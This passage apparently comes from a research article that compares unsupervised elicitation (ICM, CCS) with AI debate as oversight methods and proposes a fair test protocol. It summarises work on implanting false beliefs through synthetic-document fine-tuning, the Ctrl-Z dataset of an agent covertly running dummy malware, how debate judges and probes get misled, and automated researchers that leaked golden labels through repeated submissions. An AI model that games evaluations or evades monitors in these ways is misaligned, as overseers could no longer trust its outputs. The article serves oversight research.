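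Even then, the items would differ, because the debates were about Python programs instead of written solutions. Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote 32 programs per problem, and Kenton and colleagues chose one right and one wrong. Problems that Gemini solved every time, or never, had no such pair, so the debate set probably leaves out many of the easiest and hardest problems. The set also has only 128 questions, so at 85% accuracy the 95% margin of error is about six points, compared with about 1.5 points for ICM's 77% on 2,971 items.

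### How PGR depends on its floor and ceiling

PGR looks like a common scale, but researchers choose its end points differently. In their 2026 work on debate training, Kenton and colleagues calculated

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 0.45$$

The floor here is the model trained without a critic, whereas in weak supervision it is the weak teacher. The closest equivalent to the weak teacher's accuracy is the judge's own accuracy at solving the validation problems, which was 66.70%.

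| Floor | Accuracy of the floor | PGR without a critic | PGR with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the judge's verdicts | 72.63% | 0 | 0.45 |
| The judge's own answers | 66.70% | 0.56 | 0.76 |

Changing the floor raises debate's score from 0.45 to 0.76, even though the trained model is the same. Training without a critic scores 0 by definition in the first row but 0.56 in the second, about the same as the first weak-to-strong results with GPT-4. Comparing debate's published 0.45 with those weak-to-strong results would make debate look worse than it is.

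Anyone who knows the ceiling $c$ and both floors can convert one PGR into the other:

$$\text{PGR}_{\text{new}} = 1 - (1 - \text{PGR}_{\text{old}}) \cdot \frac{c - f_{\text{old}}}{c - f_{\text{new}}}$$

The choice of ceiling can matter just as much. ICM's PGR of 0.96 on GSM8K is based on a ceiling of 78%, the accuracy reached with 2,560 golden labels. With the full training set that Shrivastava and colleagues used, the ceiling would be about 88%, and ICM's PGR would fall to about 0.72 if its accuracy stayed the same. If the floor were also raised to 61%, the accuracy Llama reaches with randomly labelled examples, PGR would be about 0.59. These two estimates may be too low, since nobody has tested whether ICM improves with more data.

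Comparing gains in percentage points does not solve the problem either, because the baselines differ. ICM gained 29 points over zero-shot prompting on GSM8K, and in the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debate gained 28 points for human judges on QuALITY. These gains are nearly equal by coincidence, since the first is measured against a base model that had trouble understanding its prompt and the second against people who had not read the story.

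### Other differences between the experiments

ICM's main results come from base models, whereas debaters and judges are usually chat models, and this difference in training can matter a lot. Wen and colleagues found that ICM with base models clearly outperformed zero-shot prompting of commercial chat models. Chat training could also make debate look better than it is because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, models trained to be honest may be bad at defending wrong answers.

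The models also come from different generations. Most of the hidden-text results use GPT-4 or models of similar age, while the experiments on code and grid puzzles use models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6. In their June update, Elasky and colleagues concluded that debate improves on consultancy when the judge is above a certain level of ability. If so, a null result with a weak judge from 2024 is little evidence of how today's judges would do. ICM's performance also depends on model size, so a difference between old scores could shrink or reverse with newer models.

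Debate scores depend heavily on who judges. Michael and colleagues reported 84% accuracy for human debates, but each judge in the better half was right at least 90% of the time. Picking the best judges afterwards exaggerates their ability, but judges varied enough that a different group could change the average. Counting only verdicts with at least 95% confidence raised accuracy to 88%, whereas ICM has to label every item, including the doubtful ones. Combining judges may also help. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate with weighted group voting raised human accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a slightly larger gain than for single judges.

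The information given to the judge or labelling model also varies. Even when nothing is hidden, a judge decides one question at a time, while ICM's model is also given many other items with their current labels. These extra items could account for part of any difference between the scores, and giving a judge solved examples might not remove that part. Kenton and colleagues gave judges up to six solved examples and found no significant improvement.

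Class balance differs too. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the larger Qwen model solved 73.7% of the programming problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of the grid puzzles, so a judge who approved every solution would be about 13 points more accurate on Qwen's solutions than on Claude's. Their macro-F1 scores reduce this problem, but they can't be subtracted from ICM's accuracy because the two metrics are different.

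Finally, a score may measure the accuracy of labels, verdicts or a trained model. ICM's 77% is the accuracy of a model on new items after training on ICM's labels. A debate score is usually the judge's accuracy on the same questions the models debated. Carro and colleagues ran a rare test of whether the benefit of debate carries over to other questions. People read a debate about one claim and then judged a related claim. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not significant.

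In their 2026 work on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues used yet another measure, the share of problems the trained model could solve. Although their 74.7% and ICM's 77% both concern mathematics and training without golden labels, the 2.3-point difference between them is meaningless.

### Which gaps matter most

The most useful missing experiment would run ICM, open consultancy and debate on the same mathematics solutions. All three already have mathematics scores, so researchers could check that each method works about as well as before and then compare them directly.

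The cells without a proper measurement follow, starting with those that would tell us most:

1. ICM on code. Debate raised macro-F1 by up to 14 points here, so ICM would have a strong competitor, and hidden tests provide good golden labels. The outcome is hard to predict because ICM's rule for mathematics does not carry over, since two different programs can both be right. ICM would need another rule or have to rely almost entirely on mutual predictability. If it still matched debate, the judge would add little accuracy when the strong model is honest.
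2. Debate and open consultancy on preferences. Developers use preference labels to train assistants, and ICM has its most practical results on this task. Debate has no comparable score. The golden labels are less reliable, however, since a judge who disagrees with a majority vote may have noticed something the voters missed.
3. Open consultancy on TruthfulQA and QuALITY, with consultants who really choose their answers. This would be cheap, and would replace results that come from reused runs. TruthfulQA is the more interesting of the two because the consultant and ICM could both fall for the same misconceptions.
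4. ICM on QuALITY. Reading the story gives a strong labelling model such an advantage over a debate judge that the result would mean little. A test with a weak model, or with ICM labelling from debate transcripts alone, would tell us more.
5. Weak supervision on QuALITY. A teacher without the story makes mistakes because it lacks information, while a small teacher with the story makes them because it lacks skill. Training a student on each set of labels would show which kind of mistake a strong model overcomes more easily.
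6. CCS on QuALITY and code, and assigned consultancy on code and preferences. CCS scored at least ten points below ICM on all three benchmarks where Wen and colleagues compared them, so it is unlikely to be the best method here. Assigned consultancy on code could show how often a judge catches a model defending a program it knows is wrong.

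## Choosing tasks on which either method could fail

Even if researchers ran ICM and debate on the same items, their choice of task could determine which method does better. Unsupervised elicitation looks for the pattern in the items that is most obvious to the model, so it does well when that pattern is truth. Burns and colleagues argued that truth is an obvious pattern, because CCS often worked with very few unlabelled pairs. Debate does well when a quote can settle the question, which is how Elasky and colleagues explain its success on QuALITY. A comparison on ordinary GSM8K solutions therefore favours elicitation, and one on hidden stories favours debate. A fair comparison also needs tasks on which each method could fail, including some on which both could.

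### When truth is not the most obvious pattern

A low CCS loss is no evidence that a probe has found the truth. Farquhar and colleagues, in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question contains the letter z. If the probe outputs $p^+ = h$ for the "Yes" text and $p^- = 1 - h$ for the "No" text, then

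$$L = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 + \min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$$

The theorem does not show that a simple probe could read such a property from a model's activations, or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this with probes that had to classify film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. When they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes sorted the prompts perfectly by their last word.

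Prompts in real datasets don't end in "banana", so Farquhar and colleagues also ran a more natural test, in which they added a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice to each review. CCS and the other unsupervised methods then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. It is less clear whether the probes had found a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might only have detected whether the word after "Alice thinks it is" matched the word at the end of the prompt.

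Another experiment ruled out that shortcut. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the prompt contained examples in which Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, because she dislikes capitalism. She gave no opinion on the final text. Almost half of the 50 CCS probes gave the answer Alice would have given about companies, although the probes differed only in their random starting weights. Two simpler unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Without golden labels, a user would have trouble telling which CCS probes to trust.

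Wen and colleagues argue that mutual predictability addresses this problem. Farquhar and colleagues had predicted that better consistency checks would not be enough, because a capable model can simulate other people's beliefs, which are also consistent. For example, once a model has inferred Alice's rule, it can predict each of her labels from the others as easily as it can predict each correct label from the other correct ones. ICM would avoid her rule only if the correct labels were more natural to the pretrained model.

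Wen and colleagues demonstrated one limit of ICM themselves. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which exactly one poem mentions the sun, and they defined that poem as the better one. The task description asked only which poem is better. ICM did no better than random guessing with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

The poem task was designed to be impossible, so it is little help in deciding which method is better. Debaters could not guess the rule behind the labels either, and a judge who already knew the rule would not need the debaters. The task is more useful as a check for leaks. If a supposedly unsupervised method scores well above 50% on it, something in the experiment has probably given away the labels, as the rule for TruthfulQA partly did.

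### Distracting features

Canavan and colleagues tested elicitation under three conditions that are common in real tasks: distracting features, unbalanced training sets and questions with no answer. They used zero-shot prompting, bootstrapping, CCS and several other probes, but not ICM or any method that fine-tunes the model, so their results are only indirect evidence about ICM. Nobody appears to have run debates under the same conditions, so all claims here about how debate would do are predictions.

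For the first condition, Canavan and colleagues showed the model a right and a wrong solution to a GSM8K problem and asked which was more correct. They then added a line in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points when they added extra punctuation to one solution, and by less than 2 when they changed its tense. They suggest that the professor's opinion is the most noticeable of these features to the model.

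Average accuracy understates the problem, because the professor is right half the time. A method that scores 95% when the professor is right and 65% when the professor is wrong still averages 80%. The two figures should be reported separately.

Features that occur naturally in the data caused more trouble. LIAR is a set of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. In the version Canavan and colleagues used, a statement's accuracy was unrelated to its political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, almost every method gave labels that matched political leaning better than accuracy. On Civil Comments, a set of comments from news sites, the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit. Every method except bootstrapping gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better. A clearly worded question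 is evidently not enough to make these methods label the right feature.

Debate should do fairly well on GSM8K, where the judge can check any line that a debater disputes. The main danger is that the judge will defer to professors, since the other debater has a strong incentive to mention the professor's opinion.

On LIAR, the prediction is less favourable to debate, because the judge cannot check the facts and a model judge may share the political leaning of the model used for elicitation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* provides some evidence that debate can work with biased judges. On disputed claims about COVID-19 and climate, human judges reached 70.1% accuracy with debate, and model judges with assigned personas reached 78.5%. Debate would therefore probably beat elicitation on LIAR, but the result could depend heavily on the judge.

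### Unbalanced training sets

Elicitation methods may also fail when nearly all the training items have the same golden label. If every solution in the training set is correct, for example, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false. CCS subtracts the average activation for each ending, so it should remove information about truth along with information about the last word.

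As expected, CCS did much worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct GSM8K solutions. But when they trained it only on incorrect solutions, it did about as well as it did with a balanced set, or better. The argument that predicted the first result also predicts a failure in the second case, so it is at best incomplete.

Their more realistic test used Ctrl-Z, a collection of ten-step sequences of computer commands. In the malicious sequences, GPT-4o mini downloads and runs a dummy malware file while pretending to do an ordinary task. The training set was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. When it was 99% or 100% safe, no method that learned from it exceeded an AUROC of 0.75.

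One probe avoided the problem because it never used the Ctrl-Z training set. It was trained instead on an easy labelled task, judging statements about which of two numbers is larger. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 with the larger Llama but only 0.67 with the smaller one. CCS could reach about 0.75 with the smaller Llama when the training set was balanced.

In the Ctrl-Z dataset, a weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones, so a method could score well by recognising the weaker model's style. Researchers should remove the safe sequences that contain the weaker model's commands before using the dataset.

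A debate judge who has had no training on the task decides each sequence separately, so the balance of a training set should make no difference. Debate would probably suffer from false alarms instead. Suppose 10 of 1,000 sequences are malicious, and after hearing a critic, the judge catches 9 of them but also rejects 5% of the safe ones. That makes about 50 false alarms, so only 15% of the rejected sequences are malicious. The 5% rate is realistic, since the critics in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues wrongly rejected 3–11% of correct programs. AUROC would not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how rare the malicious sequences are, so researchers should also report what share of the rejected sequences are malicious.

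### Questions with no answer

Some questions have no correct answer, and a good method should not be confident about them. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with normative political claims, such as those about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. Correct solutions should get very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low, and political claims something in between.

They measured this with relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores on GSM8K and $P$ the scores on political claims, with means $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. Then

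$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G)}{\frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(G) + \frac{1}{2}\text{Var}(P) + \frac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Suppose half the mathematics scores are 1 and half are −1. If every political claim scores 0, $R$ is 1, which is ideal. If the political scores are also split evenly between 1 and −1, $R$ is 0.5. If they are split evenly between 5 and 3 instead, $R$ is only 0.1, because the method mainly separates politics from mathematics.

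Every unsupervised method and the probe that learned from number comparisons had a relative confidence below 0.6, although some of the unsupervised methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. Even at 0.6, and with equal means, the political scores would vary about 80% as widely as the mathematics scores. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes the same experiments, gives two reasons for the low relative confidence. Some methods learned to tell mathematics from politics, while bootstrapping treated political claims as facts and ended up marking all the liberal ones correct.

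Debate might do better here if the judge reports a probability, because two good opposing cases are a sign that a question has no settled answer. But if the judge has to name a winner, the verdict may depend on which side the debaters argue better. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), four models debated 145 subjective questions, most of them moral dilemmas, and were more persuasive when they defended the position they already held. If both debaters lean liberal, the judge's verdicts will probably lean liberal too, which is the same error that bootstrapping produced.

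Speaking order could also create false confidence. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker had a significant advantage. Running each debate in both orders and averaging the judge's probabilities would remove most of this effect.

### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to make elicitation more reliable. One was ensembling, based on the idea that even if the most obvious pattern is political leaning, a less obvious one may be truth. They combined 128 or 256 probes in a weighted sum of their scores. In one version, a probe counted positively if it agreed with the ensemble so far on more than half of the items, and negatively otherwise. This requires no labels, but if most probes tracked the same distracting pattern, that pattern would dominate the combined score.

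The other idea is to use an easy labelled task to identify which patterns are related to truth. One version gave each probe in the ensemble a weight proportional to $e^{(\text{AUROC} - 0.5)/0.1}$, where AUROC is its score on the number comparisons. A probe that scores 0.9 gets about 20 times the weight of one that scores 0.6. Another version trained a single probe on the CCS loss for the hard task plus a supervised loss for the easy one.

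These methods helped only sometimes. Ensembles of probes based on principal component analysis were the only methods that avoided following political leaning on LIAR, but they still confused toxicity with sexual explicitness on Civil Comments. No method did well on all three conditions. Without golden labels, a user would not know whether an ensemble had helped, so a comparison with debate should choose the ensemble before scoring.

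### Facts that a judge cannot check

These conditions mostly put elicitation at risk. To put debate at risk, a task should instead be one where the strong model knows the answer, the items have no other distracting features, and the judge cannot confirm what the debaters say. One example is asking whether a small city is north or south of the equator. The debaters have no passage to quote, and a dishonest debater can falsely claim that the city is in another country.

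A strong model's own labels would probably beat debate here. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments on little-known facts, debate helped most model judges little and made some less accurate. Judges may also ignore or misuse a good critic, as they did on some of the programming problems, and this is more likely when they cannot check the fact in dispute.

### A false belief that everyone shares

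The hardest case for both methods is a false belief held by the labelling model and both debaters. This could easily happen, because researchers would normally use copies of the same model for all three. Elicitation would find labels that fit the false belief, and these labels would predict each other well. Debate depends on an opponent who can expose the error, but the opponent would hold the same false belief.

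How debate would fail depends on its format. In proposer-critic debate, the critic would probably approve the wrong answer or attack it for irrelevant reasons. Assigned debate guarantees that one debater argues for the right answer, but that debater would be arguing against its own belief, which made models less persuasive in the experiments on subjective questions.

Some indirect evidence comes from models that discuss a question without a judge. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three rounds of discussion improved majority accuracy only slightly and led to more unanimous wrong answers than having models reflect without discussion. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) offers a theoretical explanation, in which discussion strengthens whatever the models already have in common, including misconceptions. Carro and colleagues also found that in groups of similar model judges, a minority that started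 with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority that started with the wrong answer corrected it. The pattern reversed in diverse groups.

To test this case properly, researchers need to create the false belief themselves, so that they know the true answers. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) developed one way to do this, fine-tuning eight models on each of 12 datasets to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. When checking addition, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts 48 as the answer to 25 + 13.

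Their dataset about cities suits this comparison better, because many judges can add but few know where every small city is. Bob thinks a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it is east of the Greenwich meridian, so he puts Sydney in the north and New York in the south. His answers all follow one simple rule, so there is no obvious reason a search for coherent labels would reject them.

To turn this into a test, researchers could put Bob's name in every prompt for the labelling model and the debaters, but leave the judge unchanged. The models would also need training to argue, since Mallen and colleagues trained them only to give short answers. Each city's coordinates provide the golden labels.

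The results suggest that CCS would do badly. Mallen and colleagues measured the performance gap recovered (PGR) between a floor, a probe trained on Bob's answers, and a ceiling, a probe trained on Alice's correct answers. On Bob's hard questions, CCS recovered 54% of the gap when trained only on Alice's easy questions, but 15% when trained on all the data. On the hemisphere questions, CCS trained on all the data recovered 9%. The best probe trained with labels for Alice's easy questions recovered 75% overall, so the models still represented much of the truth internally.

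This means a quirky model is closer to someone imitating Bob than to someone who believes him. That might help debate, because a debater may mention that Sydney is in Australia, and a judge who knows where Australia is can work out the answer from that.

Synthetic document fine-tuning creates a deeper belief. It trains a model on thousands of generated documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that present a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to make a Llama model believe, for example, that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Most of the implanted beliefs survived four rounds of argument with another model, and the Llama model often tried to persuade the other model to accept them. Even probes trained on labelled general knowledge usually classified the false claim as true and the correct one as false. The technique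 worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a wrong law of gravity, so a test should use plausible false claims.

Elicitation would probably choose the implanted claim with confidence. Assigned debate would have a small chance of reaching the correct answer, because the model still remembers some of what it knew. In one transcript, a model acknowledged that 350°F is common advice before choosing 450°F. A debater assigned the correct answer could make the same point, and a judge without the false belief might accept it.

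A large test needs many false beliefs, and Slocum and colleagues usually trained a separate model for each. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained one model to act on any claim placed in a special part of its prompt. After training on 10,000 claims, the model was tested on new ones. On simple questions, it acted on them 86% of the time, compared with 9% for the original model. But it gave up its beliefs more easily when a user pushed back. Since debate involves a lot of pushback, this prompt-based technique could make debate look safer than it is. Implanting several plausible claims in one model by ordinary document fine-tuning would be a better test.

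Researchers should run these debates with the false belief in both debaters, in one, and in neither. If debate fails only when both have it, the shared belief is the likely cause. If it fails in all three versions, the judge probably could not follow the arguments.

### Six recommended tasks

The GSM8K tasks should use one right and one wrong solution per problem, which also prevents a method from scoring well by counting which answer is most common. On the tasks with a false rule or a distraction, researchers should separately score the items where the rule or distraction conflicts with the truth.

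| Task | Source of true answers | What it tests | Result that counts against elicitation | Result that counts against debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K pairs, with a professor backing one solution at random | Reference solutions | Resistance to a distracting opinion | Accuracy falls sharply when the professor is wrong | The judge sides with the professor after hearing what the error is |
| Ctrl-Z commands, with 50% or 99% safe training data | Whether the model that wrote the commands had orders to attack | Detection of rare cases | AUROC falls when the training data are 99% safe | The judge raises more false alarms than without a critic, but catches no more attacks |
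| GSM8K solutions mixed with political claims | Reference solutions for the mathematics; no correct answer for the politics | Confidence when a question has no answer | Political scores are as extreme as mathematics scores | The judge is confident, and favours the debaters' own political side |
| Hemispheres of small cities, with unaltered models | Map coordinates | Facts the judge cannot check | Labels are no better than zero-shot answers | Verdicts are less accurate than the strong model's own answers |
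| Hemispheres of small cities, with Bob's rule | Map coordinates | A shared error when the model still represents the truth | Labels follow Bob's rule | The judge adopts Bob's rule after the debate |
| Plausible false claims implanted with documents | The true claim that each false one replaced | A deeply held false belief | Labels match the implanted claims | Verdicts match the implanted claims more often than the judge's answers did before the debate |

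## Running a fair head-to-head test

Even on a well-chosen task, a comparison of ICM and debate is unfair if one method gets a better model, more information or more human help. A fair test takes seven steps, and researchers should settle most of the details before they run either method.

### Step 1: Use one model family

ICM works on base models, whereas debaters and judges have to follow instructions, so the two methods can't use the same model. The closest match is a model family with published base and instruction-tuned checkpoints (saved versions of the weights) of the same size, plus a smaller instruction-tuned model to serve as the judge. ICM runs on the large base checkpoint, and copies of the large instruction-tuned checkpoint debate each other.

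The large base and instruction-tuned checkpoints should also each label every item without ICM or debate, because instruction tuning can matter more than the method. In an invented example, ICM raises the base model from 62% to 83% and debate gets the judge to 79%, but the instruction-tuned model beats both by scoring 85% when asked directly. That model should answer each item once immediately and once after reasoning, since ICM uses the probability of a single word while debaters can think at length.

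Also running bootstrapping on the instruction-tuned checkpoint would help separate the effect of the method from the effect of the checkpoint. Running debate on base models instead is unlikely to work. Sang and colleagues tried it, and the long transcripts seem to have confused their judge.

A test with only model judges can't establish how well debate helps people. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected far more of people's beliefs than it reversed, but was less reliable for model judges. If people are too expensive for the whole test, they can judge a random subset. Every judge should give an answer before reading the transcript, so that the researchers can count corrections and reversals separately.

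### Step 2: Choose the arms

The arms of an experiment are the conditions it compares. Nine are worth running, in addition to the two checkpoints alone.

| Arm | What produces the label | Why include it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The judge, without help | Floor for consultancy and debate |
| Open consultancy | The judge, after the strong model defends its own label | Measures what one-sided help adds |
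| Critique only | The judge, after one critique of that label | Cheaper version of debate |
| Debate | The judge, after a critique and rebuttals | Main method |
| Bootstrapping | The base model, in repeated rounds of few-shot labelling | Cheaper rival to ICM |
| ICM | The base model, in a search for coherent labels | Main method |
| Weak supervision | The strong model, trained on the judge's unaided labels | Tests whether training alone corrects the judge's mistakes |
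| Golden labels | The strong model, trained on correct labels | Ceiling |
| Hybrid | The judge, after a debate and a look at ICM's label | Tests whether the methods add to each other |

All the arms should grade the same solutions. Elasky and colleagues kept the proposer's first answer fixed across their formats, so any difference between formats came from the added arguments and not from chance differences in the first answer. A comparison with ICM can keep labels fixed in the same way. The strong model labels each solution once, the consultant argues for that label, and the critic may agree with it or attack it.

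A team with a small budget could keep only the two checkpoints and the judge-alone, critique-only, bootstrapping and ICM conditions. The team could still answer most of the question with this smaller test, because rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, and bootstrapping came close to ICM's published results.

### Step 3: Give each method the same information

The consistency rule gives ICM extra information. On Natalia's problem, if the model assigns a high probability to 72 being right, the rule implies that 24 is wrong. A judge who sees only the solution ending in 24 can't make this inference, so for a fair test the judge must see the same group of solutions and the same rule.

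Researchers can also apply the rule to the judge's verdicts. If the judge gives the solution ending in 72 a probability of 0.8 and the one ending in 24 a probability of 0.6, both pass a cut-off of 0.5. The rule would keep "true" for the more probable solution and change the other to "false", much as ICM repairs its own contradictions.

The groups must not depend on golden labels. For mathematics, a program can compare the final answers. For TruthfulQA, where the published rule leaked information, people or a separate model could decide which answers contradict each other without seeing which are true. Two contradictory answers can both be false, so the rule should never force them to have opposite labels.

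ICM and debate are also worth running without the groups. If ICM falls from 83% to 76% and debate stays at 79%, the groups explain ICM's lead.

The final test of a trained model should not use the rule. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that someone with a real problem may have only one proposed answer to check. On GSM8K, using the rule would also make the test easier, because the model would only have to choose between two solutions.

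### Step 4: Count the human input

People write the prompts for both methods, even though they don't label the items, and small changes to the prompts can have large effects. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the original prompt required the judge to work through an example, treat the proposer's defence as biased, name a failing input before rejecting a program, and lean towards "correct" when in doubt. With the larger Qwen pair, removing these instructions raised macro-F1 by 8 points in consultancy but by only 1 in debate, which roughly halved debate's advantage.

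Each arm should get the same number of prompt variants. Researchers should choose among the variants using the same small set of labelled development items, and report how many labels they used. A method that needs 100 labelled items to find a good prompt isn't strictly unsupervised, even if 100 labels are easy to get.

ICM also needs a consistency rule, a value for $\alpha$ (the weight on mutual predictability) and a point at which to stop the search. Researchers should choose all three without golden labels.

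The same goes for the direction of a CCS probe, if the test includes one. Using golden labels to pick the better direction would raise the average accuracy of a probe that guesses at random from 50% to about 54% on 100 balanced items. Researchers could instead pick the direction that agrees with the base model's zero-shot labels on most items.

The largest human contribution is the training of the debaters and the judge. Wen and colleagues note that the Llama 2 chat models were trained on nearly 30,000 human demonstrations and 3 million preference judgments. ICM on a base model uses none of this data. The difference hardly matters to someone who just wants the most accurate labels today, because the chat model already exists. It matters much more for studying what happens when people can no longer give good feedback, because a chat model may have learned their mistakes.

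### Step 5: Match or report compute

ICM and debate use computing power so differently that matching them exactly would be silly. When ICM has labelled $n$ items, each further step runs the model about $n$ times, with about $n$ items in the prompt each time. If an item takes 150 tokens and needs only one step, labelling 256 items requires the model to process about

$$150 \times (1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 256^2) \approx 840 \text{ million tokens}$$

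unless the software reuses work from earlier prompts. Debates that use 10,000 tokens per item would take about 2.6 million tokens for the same 256 items. Equal token counts would allow more than 300 debates on every item.

It is better to report processor hours and cost for each method, and to test each at several budgets. For debate, the judge could score a solution after one critique, or average its scores over four or sixteen critiques. If accuracy stops rising after four critiques, more computing power would probably not help debate catch up. Bootstrapping gives a similar check on ICM. The totals should also include the cost of training any models and the time human judges spend.

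### Step 6: Score both the labels and a student

Every method should label the same pool of perhaps 2,500 training items. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the base checkpoint (the student) on each method's labels, using the same settings, and test all the students on new items. Each method gets one score for its labels and another for its student.

The two scores can rank the methods differently because equally accurate labels are not always equally useful, as the ablations by Wen and colleagues showed. A useful control for each method is to train another student on golden labels with enough random errors added to match the accuracy of that method's labels.

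Using the base checkpoint as the student may favour ICM, because that checkpoint also produced ICM's labels. Training a second student from an unrelated model family would test this. If ICM's advantage disappears with the second student, its labels suited the base checkpoint and were not better in general.

Chance also affects whole runs. In an ICM run that goes badly, many labels are wrong together, and a larger test set can't correct for that. Researchers should start the search from at least five random seeds, train a student on each result, and report every run, including any that collapse. They should also train the debate students from several seeds.

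### Step 7: Lock the test labels away

Someone who runs none of the methods should hold the golden labels for the test items. Each arm submits its labels once, and that person releases the scores only after every arm has submitted.

The limit is necessary because unlimited submissions can reveal the golden labels, as they did to Wen and colleagues' automated researchers. People can also misuse the scores by accident if they rerun a method after a disappointing result and keep the settings that score best.

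Before submitting anything, the team should write down the main comparison, the smallest difference that would matter, and the rules for excluding items. Some models will fail to finish some debates. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions and compared formats only on items valid in all of them. This treats the arms equally but could hide a higher failure rate in one method, so a second analysis should count each failure as a wrong answer.

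Nine arms make 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good, we would still expect almost two pairs to differ "significantly" at the 5% level. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this with Holm's method, which compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/36, the next with 0.05/35, and so on until one fails. The library includes every pair in the correction, not just those someone wants to report. Choosing in advance ICM against debate as the one main comparison avoids most of the statistical power loss from this correction.

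The label holder can also test the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, and positive controls, which compare samples known to differ. Here, the null test would compare two runs of the same debate arm. For a positive control, the holder could replace enough correct verdicts with wrong ones to lower accuracy by five percentage points. An analysis that misses this difference would probably also miss a real one of the same size.

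### How many items the test needs

ICM and debate mark the same items, so only the items on which they disagree reveal which is better. Let $p$ be the share of items that exactly one method gets right, and $d$ the difference in accuracy the test should be able to detect. Connor published the formula for the number of items in 1987, and Zarathu's *mcnemar 2 sided* includes code for it:

$$n = \left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}\sqrt{p} + z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{p - d^2}}{d}\right)^2$$

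In this formula, $\alpha$ is the significance level, not ICM's weight, and $1-\beta$ is the power, the chance of detecting a difference of size $d$. For a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84.

| Difference to detect | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement | 30% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 155 | 234 |
| 5 points | 312 | 626 | 940 |
| 4 points | 489 | 979 | 1,470 |
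| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,923 | 5,885 |

The last row matters for the students in step 6, because their scores usually differ less than their training labels' accuracies do.

Pairing reduces the number of items needed. Detecting a difference between 83% and 79% takes 979 items if both methods are tested on the same ones, but about 1,500 items per method if each is tested on separate ones.

Nobody knows the rate of disagreement in advance. Methods with accuracies of 83% and 79% could disagree on 4% to 38% of items, and the test would need between 194 and 1,862 items depending on that rate. Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare two diagnostic tests. *Sample size re-estimation in paired comparative diagnostic accuracy studies* (McCray, Titman and colleagues, 2017) describes a pancreatic cancer study that needed between 186 and 598 patients to compare how often two procedures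 detect the disease, and recommends recalculating the number partway through.

This is even easier for true-or-false labels, because counting disagreements doesn't require golden labels. The team can run both methods on 200 items and count how often their labels differ without learning which method is ahead. McCray and colleagues warn against treating such an early figure as exact. If the methods disagree on 40 of the 200 items, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 26%. Planning for 26% instead of 20% raises the number of items needed to detect a four-point difference from 979 to 1,274.

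The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which fails when several claims belong to one question. A method that misunderstands the question may get all of them wrong. With $m$ claims per question, the required number of items grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, within a question, of the difference between the two methods. With four claims per question and a correlation of one sixth, the design effect is 1.5, and 979 items become about 1,470.

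The effect can be much larger. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without this correction. On DROP, a reading comprehension benchmark with many questions per passage, the corrected error was three times as large, a design effect of about 9. On RACE-H, another such benchmark, it was only 10% larger. These figures are for a single model's score, and the difference between two methods may cluster less. But the problem is widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

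Running several debates per item and averaging their scores also makes the test more sensitive. In one of Miller's hypothetical examples with 198 questions, using ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Miller advises against reducing a model's randomness setting for this purpose, since this changes the model's behaviour and can make the scores noisier.

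### A worked example

Suppose a test has 175 factual questions, each with four proposed answers, two true and two false, for a total of 700 items. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Debate right | Debate wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
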